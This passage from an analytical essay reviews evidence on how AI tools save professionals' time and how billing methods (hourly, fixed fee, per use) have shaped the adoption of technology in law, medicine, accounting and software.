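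Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity in five of the six tasks by between 50% and 130%. The matching cuts in hours are smaller. If quality stays the same, a student who is 50% more productive needs a third less time, and one who is 130% more productive needs 57% less. The earlier example of a matter that falls from 20 hours to 12 represents a productivity gain of 67%, which is towards the cautious end of the range. But if the productivity measure gives credit for quality as well as speed, the students saved fewer hours than this conversion suggests, and a firm that bills by the hour would lose less revenue.

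A successor trial in 2026 put more weight on what AI does to a lawyer's own reasoning. As Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz recruited about 100 upper-level law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, sets out the four steps:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo stating the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
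2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, with no AI and no sources.
3. Both groups had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's facts, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini.

In the first step, the AI group finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better. It also did better in the third step, when neither group had AI. The revisions were less successful. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. This makes it harder to apply student trials to experienced lawyers, whose drafts tend to be strong already.

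These assignments were also self-contained, with all the materials supplied. On a real matter, a lawyer has to get facts from the client, wait for the other side and take responsibility for the result. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) observe that legal practice has changed little despite what the technology can do. They suggest this is because lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand an AI answer to a complex or unfamiliar question well enough to judge it. If that is right, checking uses up some of the time saved, and even a firm that charges fixed fees would be slow to use AI.

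### AI scribes in the clinic

Medicine has better evidence from working professionals, mostly about AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinical note for the doctor to edit. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual methods. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent in each note by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX.

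However, the physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, and the averages cover all visits. If Nabla saved no time when it was switched off, an average saving of 23 seconds per note works out to about 78 seconds for each visit in which a physician used it. Other studies found similar savings per visit. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared pilot users with matched colleagues and found a saving of 1.8 minutes per appointment, or 15.9%.

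AI scribes save far more documentation time in simulated visits than in real ones. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time in simulated visits by 69%, from 36% of the visit to 11%, but did not significantly shorten the visits overall. Part of the difference between simulated and real visits may be that many doctors already use templates, dictation or text copied from the last visit.

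The time saving was somewhat larger in a second randomised trial than in UCLA's. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin received a scribe called Abridge in three randomly ordered waves. They used it for a median of 71% of notes and spent about 20 minutes less a day writing notes. After-hours work also fell, but the fall was no longer significant after the researchers removed outliers. Automated ratings of nearly 8,000 notes averaged 4.4 for accuracy and 4.0 for synthesis on a five-point scale.

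Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, who co-wrote a commentary on the two trials, put the savings at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post that OncoDaily reproduced. Singh warned that even these figures could be overestimates because of how the records system logs time, and that AI scribes might not pay for themselves through extra visits. Wisconsin instead cut costs by $4.4 million because the number of its clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35.

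A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It followed 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five American academic medical centres. At four of the centres, clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the researchers compared changes in each group's time rather than total time. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes, or 10%, less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Their total time in the records system fell by only 13 minutes, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

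These clinicians averaged only about 28 visits a week before they got the scribe, so few can have had five full days of appointments. Their weekly saving is therefore well short of the 80 minutes implied when people quote the 16 minutes as a daily saving, as they often do.

In the same study, clinicians saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. The sixteen minutes saved are 3.3% of eight hours, so clinicians seem to have filled about half the freed time with visits. That makes f about 0.5 in the law firm formulas, although the confidence interval for the extra visits allows anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The matched comparison found no change in the number of appointments.

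Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week, but Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of users reached that level. Fees probably don't explain most of the low use. Insurers mostly don't pay separately for writing notes, so a scribe saves time that professionals should be happiest to lose. Doctors who bill a visit by total time are an exception, and scribes may also affect what a clinic bills. Other causes could include notes that take as long to correct as to write.

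Doctors are also poor judges of their own savings. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 physicians who chose to adopt a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of those who answered a survey, 86.5% thought it had reduced their documentation time. The records system showed that average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, though without a control group the study can't establish how much of the fall was due to the scribe. But the physicians who felt they had saved more time had not reliably saved more. Perhaps they were reporting relief at not having to remember everything, which is valuable but doesn't free time for another patient. Surveys in which lawyers or accountants estimate their own savings deserve the same suspicion.

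### Accountants and the problem of who adopts

The main source for accounting is a field study by Jungho Choi and Chloe Xie. They combined a survey of 277 accountants with transaction data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use one company's AI-based software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time away from routine data entry. According to CFO Dive, firms using AI also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

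The time saved cannot alone explain why accountants who use AI have 55% more clients. An accountant who frees 8.5% of the week and spends all of it on new clients can take on only about 9% more. AI may also have sped up the remaining work, but accountants with many clients were probably keener to adopt AI in the first place. In the registration for *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge that firms chose whether to use AI, and plan a randomised test in which about 300 accountants would categorise transactions and reconcile accounts. Until such a test has results, the 8.5% is the safer guide to the time AI frees, and the 55% is best read as a description of who uses AI.

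The faster close has less to do with hours worked than it appears. A firm can finish the books a week earlier because entries no longer sit in a queue, even if staff spend almost as much time on them as before. Stanford GSB reports that junior staff gained less from the software than senior accountants did. Senior accountants stepped in when the software signalled low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept doubtful entries. A firm that plans to give AI-assisted work to its lowest-paid staff may therefore save less than it expects.

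### Programmers, who rarely bill by the hour

Programmers are a useful comparison because most of them are paid a salary. If AI saves them time but they don't finish more products, hourly billing is not the reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they go in. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing the growth common to everyone in the company, whether or not they used AI, the researchers' main estimate is a 46% increase for developers at the level of AI use seen in April 2026.

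The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use more AI. The typical pull request got bigger, so developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

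The difficulty came at the review stage. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse more changes afterwards, so the drop in human review may have done little harm. A law firm has less freedom to rely on automated review, because its lawyers must answer for what they file.

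Heavy use was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour bills $856 in a little over two hours.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed programming work through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by the time of the study. Developers with all the tools made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install). More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces,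 but total use of new apps did not increase.

Their explanation is that AI-written code and human effort are poor substitutes. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs only work in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes able to stand in for the other. The estimate here is 0.25. To see what that implies, take a simplified version with one stage and equal weights:

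Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is the human effort that turns it into a product, and both start at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8, matching the increase in commits, and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even if A grows without limit, output stays below 1.26.

A legal matter has the same kind of bottleneck. Suppose lawyers spend 12 of the 20 hours on research and drafting and eight on meetings, negotiation and checking. If AI cuts the first part by 57%, the top of the range from the student trial, the matter takes about 13 hours, a saving of 34%. If the lawyers also need two more hours to check the AI's work, the saving drops to 24%. An hourly firm can still bill for those eight or ten hours, so the bottleneck that limits a software company's gains from AI protects some of the law firm's income. If a firm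 drafts twice as fast but completes no more matters, the reason may be this bottleneck rather than how it charges.

### Trials of older tools

Most of these results are for tools that newer ones have surpassed. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the registration for the trial of o1-preview and Vincent, dates the experiment to October and November 2024, and the UCLA scribe trial ended in January 2025. The successor law trial, published in April 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google had by then released Gemini 3 and a preview of 3.1. The programmer studies are the most current. The one at the software company runs to April 2026 and covers the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though the data don't show which model each developer used.

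Programming also provides the best evidence of how the gains change as tools improve. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, three companies gave an early code-completion tool to a random selection of their developers, who completed 26% more tasks. Demirer and colleagues find 40% more commits with code completion, 140% more when developers add agents that write code alongside them, and 180% more when they also add agents that work unattended. Releases rose much less, by 10% with code completion and 30% with all three kinds of tool. However, He and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI.

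For research and drafting, the student trials more likely understate than overstate what a lawyer could save today, but it would be a mistake to scale up the saving on a whole matter at the same pace. AI scribes can save less time at most, because the clinicians in the five-centre study spent about 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight hours of appointments and still have to read what the software writes.

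### What happens when pay stays the same

None of the studies cited here varies how professionals are paid. The law students had no clients to bill. UCSF deliberately didn't tie use of its scribe to any expectation of higher billing, and the software company set a target without changing pay. The results therefore don't show whether a firm would use a tool if the time it saved reduced the firm's fees.

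Randomised trials measure time savings well because the researchers decide who gets the AI, so people's own motives for using or avoiding it cannot distort the comparison. Those motives include the fear of losing fees, so the trials are ill suited to studying how pricing affects adoption. When clinicians opt in, as at most of the five medical centres, their choices are visible, but nobody has compared clinicians who would gain from the saved time with otherwise similar ones who would lose from it.

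A fairly cheap experiment could test directly how pay affects lawyers' use of AI. Researchers could give practising lawyers the same ten contracts to review and an AI tool they were free to ignore, then pay a random third of them by the hour, a third per contract and a third a flat sum for all ten. They could then compare how many lawyers in each group opened the tool, and for which contracts. With only ten contracts available, lawyers on hourly pay would earn less by finishing early, so the incentive model predicts that they would use the tool least. If they could take on more contracts whenever they finished, working faster would no longer reduce their pay, and their reluctance to use the tool should largely disappear.

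Such a test would be more informative about lawyers who practise alone than about large firms, where the buyers and users of AI are often different people. It would also leave out competition from cheaper rivals.

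## Earlier changes in payment rules and their effect on technology

Insurers and governments have repeatedly changed how they pay hospitals, doctors and lawyers, and economists have compared what happened to technology before and after. These changes came before generative AI, and the technologies were mostly scanners, surgical units and early image-reading software. But unlike in the trials of AI tools, people's income depended on what they did.

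### A fixed payment for each hospital stay

Until 1983, Medicare repaid hospitals for a share of their spending, whether on nurses or machines. If Medicare patients accounted for 40% of a hospital's inpatient days, Medicare covered about 40% of its inpatient costs. In October 1983 it began paying a fixed amount for each patient, based mainly on the diagnosis. For the first eight years, this amount covered only running costs such as pay and supplies, and Medicare went on repaying its share of spending on buildings and equipment. A hospital that hired another nurse now had to meet the whole cost itself, but Medicare still repaid part of the cost of a new scanner.

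*Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (Acemoglu and Finkelstein, 2008) compared hospitals that depended heavily on Medicare with hospitals that did not, because any effect of the new rule should have been largest where Medicare's share of patient days was highest. That share averaged 38% in 1983 but varied widely between hospitals, and the rule did not apply to psychiatric, children's and some other hospitals. The data cover about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986 and exclude four states that had their own payment rules.

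The study measured the balance between equipment and labour by dividing each hospital's depreciation (the yearly cost of its buildings and equipment) by its running costs. This ratio averaged 4.5%. The estimate implies that the ratio would have risen by 1.13 percentage points at a hospital with only Medicare patients, and so by about 0.43 points, or roughly 10%, at the average hospital, with a Medicare share of 38%. Nearly all of the increase came from lower running costs, which by the third year were about 7% lower at the average hospital than they would otherwise have been. Spending on equipment and buildings hardly changed.

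Hospitals also took up new technology faster. The average hospital had about 25 of the facilities on the American Hospital Association's list, such as a blood bank or a CT scanner, and the new rule added about one more. Acemoglu and Finkelstein looked at ten advanced technologies separately. After they allowed for the chance that one test in ten might succeed by luck, three had clearly spread faster: CT scanners, open-heart surgery and neonatal intensive care. Most experts had expected a fixed payment to slow the spread of expensive technology. It probably had the opposite effect because intensive treatment at the start lets patients go home sooner, which saves a lot of nursing. Stays did get shorter at the hospitals with more Medicare patients.

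The result for equipment and labour is less secure than the one for technology, because much of it depends on the comparison with the exempt hospitals, which are unusual. When Acemoglu and Finkelstein compared only hospitals of the same type, the yearly rise in the ratio was about a third of their main estimate and only borderline significant. The estimate of an extra facility barely changed. The result for neonatal intensive care is puzzling, because newborn babies are not on Medicare. Hospitals may have turned their attention to patients who now paid better, or charged some of the cost of these units to Medicare. The data also show only whether a hospital had a facility, not how often anyone used it.

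Medicare's favourable treatment of equipment ended in 2001, when its fixed payment came to cover equipment as well. Hospitals still have a reason to save the time of staff on their payroll, which should help AI that does the work of nurses, technicians and clerks. The study is a much weaker guide to AI that does the work of doctors, because most American doctors in the 1980s were not on the hospital's payroll and billed separately, so their time was not among the costs hospitals were trying to cut.

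A hospital can also save money on a fixed payment by doing too little for the patient. Acemoglu and Finkelstein review earlier research, which found that admissions, length of stay and spending fell after 1983 but found no substantial harm to patients' health. Much of that research only compared the years before and after, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Managed care and the MRI scanner

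Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are insurers that usually pay for care with either a fixed sum per member per period or negotiated, discounted fees. Their growth in the 1980s and 1990s gradually changed how hospitals in some cities were paid. A hospital paid a fixed sum earns nothing extra from a scan but still has to pay for the scanner.

In *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, Baker (2000) found that hospitals adopted magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners more slowly between 1983 and 1993 in areas where HMOs had a larger market share. Doctors in those areas also ordered markedly fewer scans. Baker and the radiologist Scott Atlas later measured the difference by comparing 250 areas where HMOs had less than a tenth of the market with 20 where they had more than a quarter, according to AuntMinnie's *HMOs with greatest market share adopt MR technology at slower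 rate*.

| Hospital MRI scanners per 100,000 people | 1993 | 1999 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with few HMO members | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Areas with many HMO members | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Areas with many HMO members added fewer scanners than other areas, but they had so few to begin with that their stock nearly tripled, while the other areas' stock little more than doubled. By 1999 the gap had grown in absolute terms but shrunk in relative terms. Baker and Atlas found no statistically significant difference in how advanced the equipment was, and they could not rule out that the areas with few HMO members were doing too many scans.

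Other technologies don't follow the same pattern. Spetz and Baker (1999), in *Has Managed Care Affected the Availability of Medical Technology?*, built an index of hospital technology that gave rare equipment more weight than common equipment, and tracked it in 261 metropolitan areas from 1983 to 1993. The index grew about as fast where HMOs were strong as where they were weak. Open-heart surgery was more available in the cities with strong HMOs. Hospitals there had to compete for HMO contracts, and the HMOs had to offer employers plans that included good hospitals, so an impressive heart unit may have been worth its cost. A related paper, *Managed Care and Medical Technology Growth*, found that managed care may have slowed the growth of technology in the mid-1980s but found little sign of this by the early 1990s. *Diagnostic Imaging* reported that a market researcher's count in 53 large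 communities showed no relationship between HMO membership and the number of MRI scanners.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the method of payment. HMOs chose which cities to enter. They also bargained over prices and often made doctors get approval before ordering a test, and either practice could keep scanners out of hospitals even under fee-for-service payment. For MRI, I would guess that the fixed sum contributed, since it made each scan a cost, but the studies do not isolate its effect.

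Less technology wasn't always worse for patients. *Managed Care, Technology Adoption, and Health Care* found that HMOs slowed the spread of mid-level neonatal units but had less effect on the most advanced ones. Seriously ill newborns do better in advanced units, and they were more likely to be treated in an advanced unit when there were fewer mid-level ones. Garber, in *Health Care*, describes a similar result for mammography. Areas with many HMO members had fewer, busier clinics, and women sometimes waited longer for an appointment, but doctors did not find their cancers any later.

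An MRI scanner adds a service, while an AI scribe shortens one that the clinic already provides. The MRI evidence is therefore relevant to AI that adds to the cost of care, such as software that measures something extra on every scan. It doesn't show that fixed payments slow AI adoption in general, because a clinic on fixed payments benefits from tools that save more in staff time than they cost.

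### Computer-aided mammography

The closest precedent for paying doctors to use AI is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The radiologist decides whether any marks matter and writes the report. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, but few clinics bought it. Installing one could cost $100,000 or more, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010), and the clinic earned nothing extra by using it.

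Congress then required Medicare to cover the software, and payments began in 2001. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the fee as $17.14 per mammogram in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003. Of the $19.13, $15.82 was for the equipment and its operation and $3.31 was for the radiologist's work. At that rate a clinic needed about 5,200 Medicare mammograms to earn back $100,000. A busy clinic could do that in a few years, after which the fee was mostly profit.

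Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) rose from 3.6% of mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. Joshua Fenton, who led several of the main studies, told Health Imaging in *AIM* that use "skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage", although nobody knew how well the software worked in ordinary practice.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) turned out not to work very well. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues examined screening at 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. Radiologists with the software read mammograms less accurately and did not find more invasive cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. Critics could object that seven facilities were too few, or that radiologists were still learning to use the software.

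A larger study answered most of these objections. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they used the software and 87.3% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught fewer cancers with CAD, perhaps because they trusted it to mark everything that mattered, but this comparison was smaller and deserves some caution. "CAD is a story of getting ahead of ourselves," Lehman said in AuntMinnie's article *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*.

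Clinics kept using CAD after the evidence went against it. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that use was stable from 2008 to 2016. By 2015 Medicare was paying only about $7 per use, but many private insurers still paid more than $20, and a clinic that already owned the software had little to gain by switching it off. A payer that introduces a fee to encourage a technology may therefore find it hard to reduce its use by cutting the fee later.

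It is hard to tell how much of the spread the fee caused, because Medicare began to pay everywhere at once and left no group of clinics without the fee for comparison. The software was also only three years old in 2001, and some growth would have come anyway, particularly as clinics replaced film with digital images that a computer could analyse directly. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* points to a shortage of radiologists who could read mammograms, which may also have made the software attractive. Use was higher in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%). That fits a financial motive, since radiologists who own their office keep the equipment part of the fee, but private offices differ from hospitals in other ways too.

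### A later test with a comparison group

The next advance in mammography, digital breast tomosynthesis, offers a better test of how payment affects adoption. Also called 3D mammography, it builds an image of the breast from several X-rays. Medicare began to cover it in 2015, but many private insurers refused, and some states passed laws requiring them to pay. *Insurance Coverage Mandates and the Adoption of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Richman, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses 9.6 million insurance claims to compare 15 states that passed such a law between 2015 and 2019 with 34 that did not.

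Two years after a state passed a law, the share of its screening mammograms done in 3D had grown by 9 percentage points more than in the other states, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 points to 16. Only 7% of women who had a 3D mammogram were paying anything towards it before the laws took effect, so savings for patients seem unlikely to explain the growth. Richman and colleagues suggest that a guarantee of payment persuaded more radiologists to buy the equipment. The average price of a 3D mammogram also fell by $39 relative to the other states, perhaps because more clinics were competing to offer it.

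States that passed a law may already have been more enthusiastic about the technology. They started with 16% of screening in 3D, against 11% elsewhere, and far more of their women lived in the Northeast. A law may also have looked like official approval. Even if the change in payment caused the whole 9-point gain over two years, that is much less than the 57 points CAD gained in five. We should expect a difference, because the laws affected only some private insurers, while Medicare's new fee applied nationwide. But part of the difference is probably growth in CAD that would have happened without the fee.

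The two cases make it likely that paying for each use speeds up adoption, and CAD shows that this can happen even with a technology that doesn't help. The same should apply fairly directly to AI that reads scans if insurers pay a separate fee for it, because the clinic would earn the fee by running the software, whether or not the result changes anything for the patient.

CAD is a poor guide to how time-saving AI will spread, because it added to radiologists' work. Even if it had caught one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, as its supporters hoped, it would also have put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms for radiologists to consider and dismiss. CAD also never threatened to replace the readings that radiologists are paid for, so it is the kind of assistive tool that the model by Fooken and colleagues predicts they will support.

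Newer software is much more accurate, and some of it replaces readings. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women there used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reading. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. American radiologists who are paid per reading would have more reason to object to such a system than they had to object to CAD.

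### Defence lawyers paid by the hour, by the case or by salary

Governments pay lawyers in several ways to defend people who can't afford one, which provides a similar test of how fees affect the amount and quality of legal work. Both matter because a lawyer on a fixed fee can save time by using a better tool or by neglecting the client.

In American federal courts, some poor defendants get a salaried public defender and others get a private lawyer whom the government pays by the hour. Radha Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, compared the two in districts where the assignment was close to random. Defendants with an hourly lawyer could expect a sentence nearly eight months longer. Differences between the two groups of lawyers, including the salaried lawyers' greater experience, accounted for a good part of the gap.

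Philadelphia paid private lawyers in murder cases largely by flat fee, with a set sum for preparation however long it took. Salaried public defenders represented one in five murder defendants. James Anderson and Paul Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), found that the public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and could expect to serve 24% less time. A lawyer on a flat fee had no financial reason to spend another day looking for witnesses. But the public defenders also worked in teams and had investigators, so the fee can't explain the whole difference.

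Hourly lawyers and flat-fee lawyers both did worse than salaried ones, which suggests that experience and support matter at least as much as the method of payment. Neither study directly compares hourly with flat fees. Ideally, such a comparison would track the same lawyers, handling the same kinds of case, as they switched from one to the other.

In 1993, England introduced standard fees for legal aid in the magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes. Until then, the government had paid solicitors for the hours they reasonably spent. Under the new system, solicitors still recorded their work and valued it at hourly rates, but the total only determined which of two fixed fees they received. The most expensive cases were exempt, and officials still assessed them individually.

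Under this design, saving time sometimes benefits a solicitor and sometimes loses them money. Suppose, using invented figures, that work worth up to £300 earns a fee of £200, and work worth between £300 and £600 earns £450. A tool that cuts a case from £500 of work to £350 leaves the fee at £450, so the solicitor keeps the whole benefit. If the tool cuts a case from £350 to £280, the solicitor saves £70 of work but loses £250 in fees. A solicitor who has done £290 of work can earn another £250 by finding £15 more to do. The same problem would arise with AI wherever a client sets fixed fees in bands and uses recorded hours to choose the band.

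### Software for reviewing documents in lawsuits

Long before generative AI, lawyers could save a great deal of paid time with technology-assisted review. In a large American lawsuit, each side must find and hand over its relevant documents, sometimes among millions of emails. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from the sample and ranks the rest.

Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation found in *Where the Money Goes* (2012) that reviewing documents took 73 cents of every dollar that large companies spent on producing electronic evidence. A year earlier, in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack had compared software-assisted review with people reading every document. The best software-assisted teams did at least as well, with people reading only about 2% of the documents. These teams were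 specialists in a research exercise, so an ordinary law firm would have saved less. The possible saving was still large, but law firms were slow to adopt the software.

Hourly billing may help explain why law firms were slow to adopt document review software. Review kept large numbers of junior lawyers steadily busy, and a firm that gave it to software would have lost most of those billable hours.

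Hourly billing may not have been the main reason lawyers were slow to adopt predictive coding. No federal judge had formally approved the method until Andrew Peck did in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and lawyers who missed important documents with an untested method risked a court penalty. Many companies had also already moved the first round of reading to contract lawyers at low rates, so their main law firms had less income to protect. Some of the resistance came from people who did not bill by the hour. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use predictive coding. The city, which has its own salaried legal department, preferred keyword search, and Peck declined to order it to switch.

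Before 2012, legal risk alone could explain most of the delay. Hourly billing is a more plausible cause of any reluctance that remained after judges accepted the method, but slow uptake alone doesn't show that. It would be more useful to compare lawsuits billed at a fixed fee with those billed by the hour after 2012. If hourly billing was the obstacle, firms should have used the software much more in the fixed-fee lawsuits.

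Generative AI can also search for documents in a legal case, but some of the old obstacles remain. The other side can still challenge the search method, and the lawyer must be able to defend it in court. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract doesn't need an opponent or a judge to accept the method, so AI could spread faster in contract drafting even if both jobs are billed by the hour.

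## AI scribes in fee-for-service clinics: evidence from billing records

Clinics usually can't bill a separate fee for AI scribes, as they can for the mammography software. But insurers base their payment for a visit partly on the doctor's note, so a scribe that writes fuller notes can raise a clinic's income even if the clinic sees no more patients.

### From saving time to raising revenue

Health systems first adopted AI scribes hoping to ease burnout and make doctors more productive, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). It was unclear at the time whether the tools would pay for themselves. But the institute already expected scribes to lead to higher-level billing under existing incentives, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Ambient Scribes Help With Burnout, But Financial Impact Unclear*.

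The executives who pay for scribes soon began to ask for financial returns. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, Mac Boyter of KLAS Research, which evaluates health software, recalls a chief medical information officer who first called scribes "magic" and now wants "coding uplift". Boyter says finance chiefs accept that clinicians love the tools but want to "see the money".

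Vendors have also changed how they market AI scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite Ambience Healthcare, which in July 2025 promoted its scribe as one that "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity, an online network for doctors, gives its scribe away, so companies that charge for theirs have to offer more than a transcript. Pennic (2026) reports in *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* that by August 2026 Ambience had tied its fees to clinical, operational and financial results. If those results include the clinic's revenue, Ambience earns more when the clinic bills more.

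### How a fuller note raises the fee

Doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels. Level 4 covers visits that involve, for example, several chronic conditions or a significant treatment decision, and level 5 covers severe illness or very complex decisions. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists the work relative value units (RVUs) for a returning patient as 1.30 at level 3 and 2.80 at level 5. At Medicare's 2025 conversion factor of about $32.35, the extra 1.5 units are worth about $49, excluding any difference in practice expenses. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* suggests a difference of $10 to $40 between levels 3 and 4.

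Suppose a patient comes in with a sore knee and mentions that a chronic lung disease has made climbing stairs harder. The doctor treats the knee and adjusts the patient's inhaler, but writes the note at the end of the day and leaves out the lung disease. The note supports billing only at level 3. A scribe would have recorded both problems, and the fuller note might support level 4. Charles Frazier, chief medical information officer of Riverside Health in Virginia, gives a similar example in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*.

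In the earlier example of a clinic that earns $100 a visit, billing $40 more for each of five visits would bring in the same revenue as seeing two extra patients, without taking more appointment time. A doctor who spends less time on notes can also avoid losing money from billing fewer minutes by billing for the complexity of the visit instead, which the fuller note makes easier to justify.

### What happened to billing at UCSF

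The most careful published estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. One of two commercial scribes was adopted by 698 physicians, and the other 867 physicians used neither. Adopters chose when to switch the scribe on, and UCSF did not require them to see more patients.

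Like Rotenstein and colleagues, the researchers compared changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' weekly RVUs had risen by 3.0 and the other physicians' by 1.2, for example, they would have attributed the difference of 1.8 to the scribe. They also adjusted for patient health, insurance type, visit length and whether the physician billed by time.

Physicians who adopted AI scribes each billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than they otherwise would have, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.75. They each had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56) and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07). Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Holmgren and colleagues value the extra RVUs at $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates.

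UCSF reports increases of 5.8% in RVUs and 2.8% in visits. RVUs per visit therefore rose about 2.9%, so roughly half of the gain came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. A modest change in billing could explain the second half. Between levels 3 and 5, each step up adds about 0.75 work RVUs on average, so billing about one visit in 19 a level higher would add the extra 0.04 per visit.

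The $3,044 estimate is rough. It multiplies the weekly gain by 52, but the gain would be closer to $2,700 for a doctor who is away for six weeks. The estimate could also understate the gain. The percentages imply that physicians billed only about 1.1 RVUs per visit before adoption, less than the work units for a level-3 visit, so the study seems to count only work units. If so, the $3,044 leaves out the practice-expense part of the fee. Private insurers also often pay more than Medicare.

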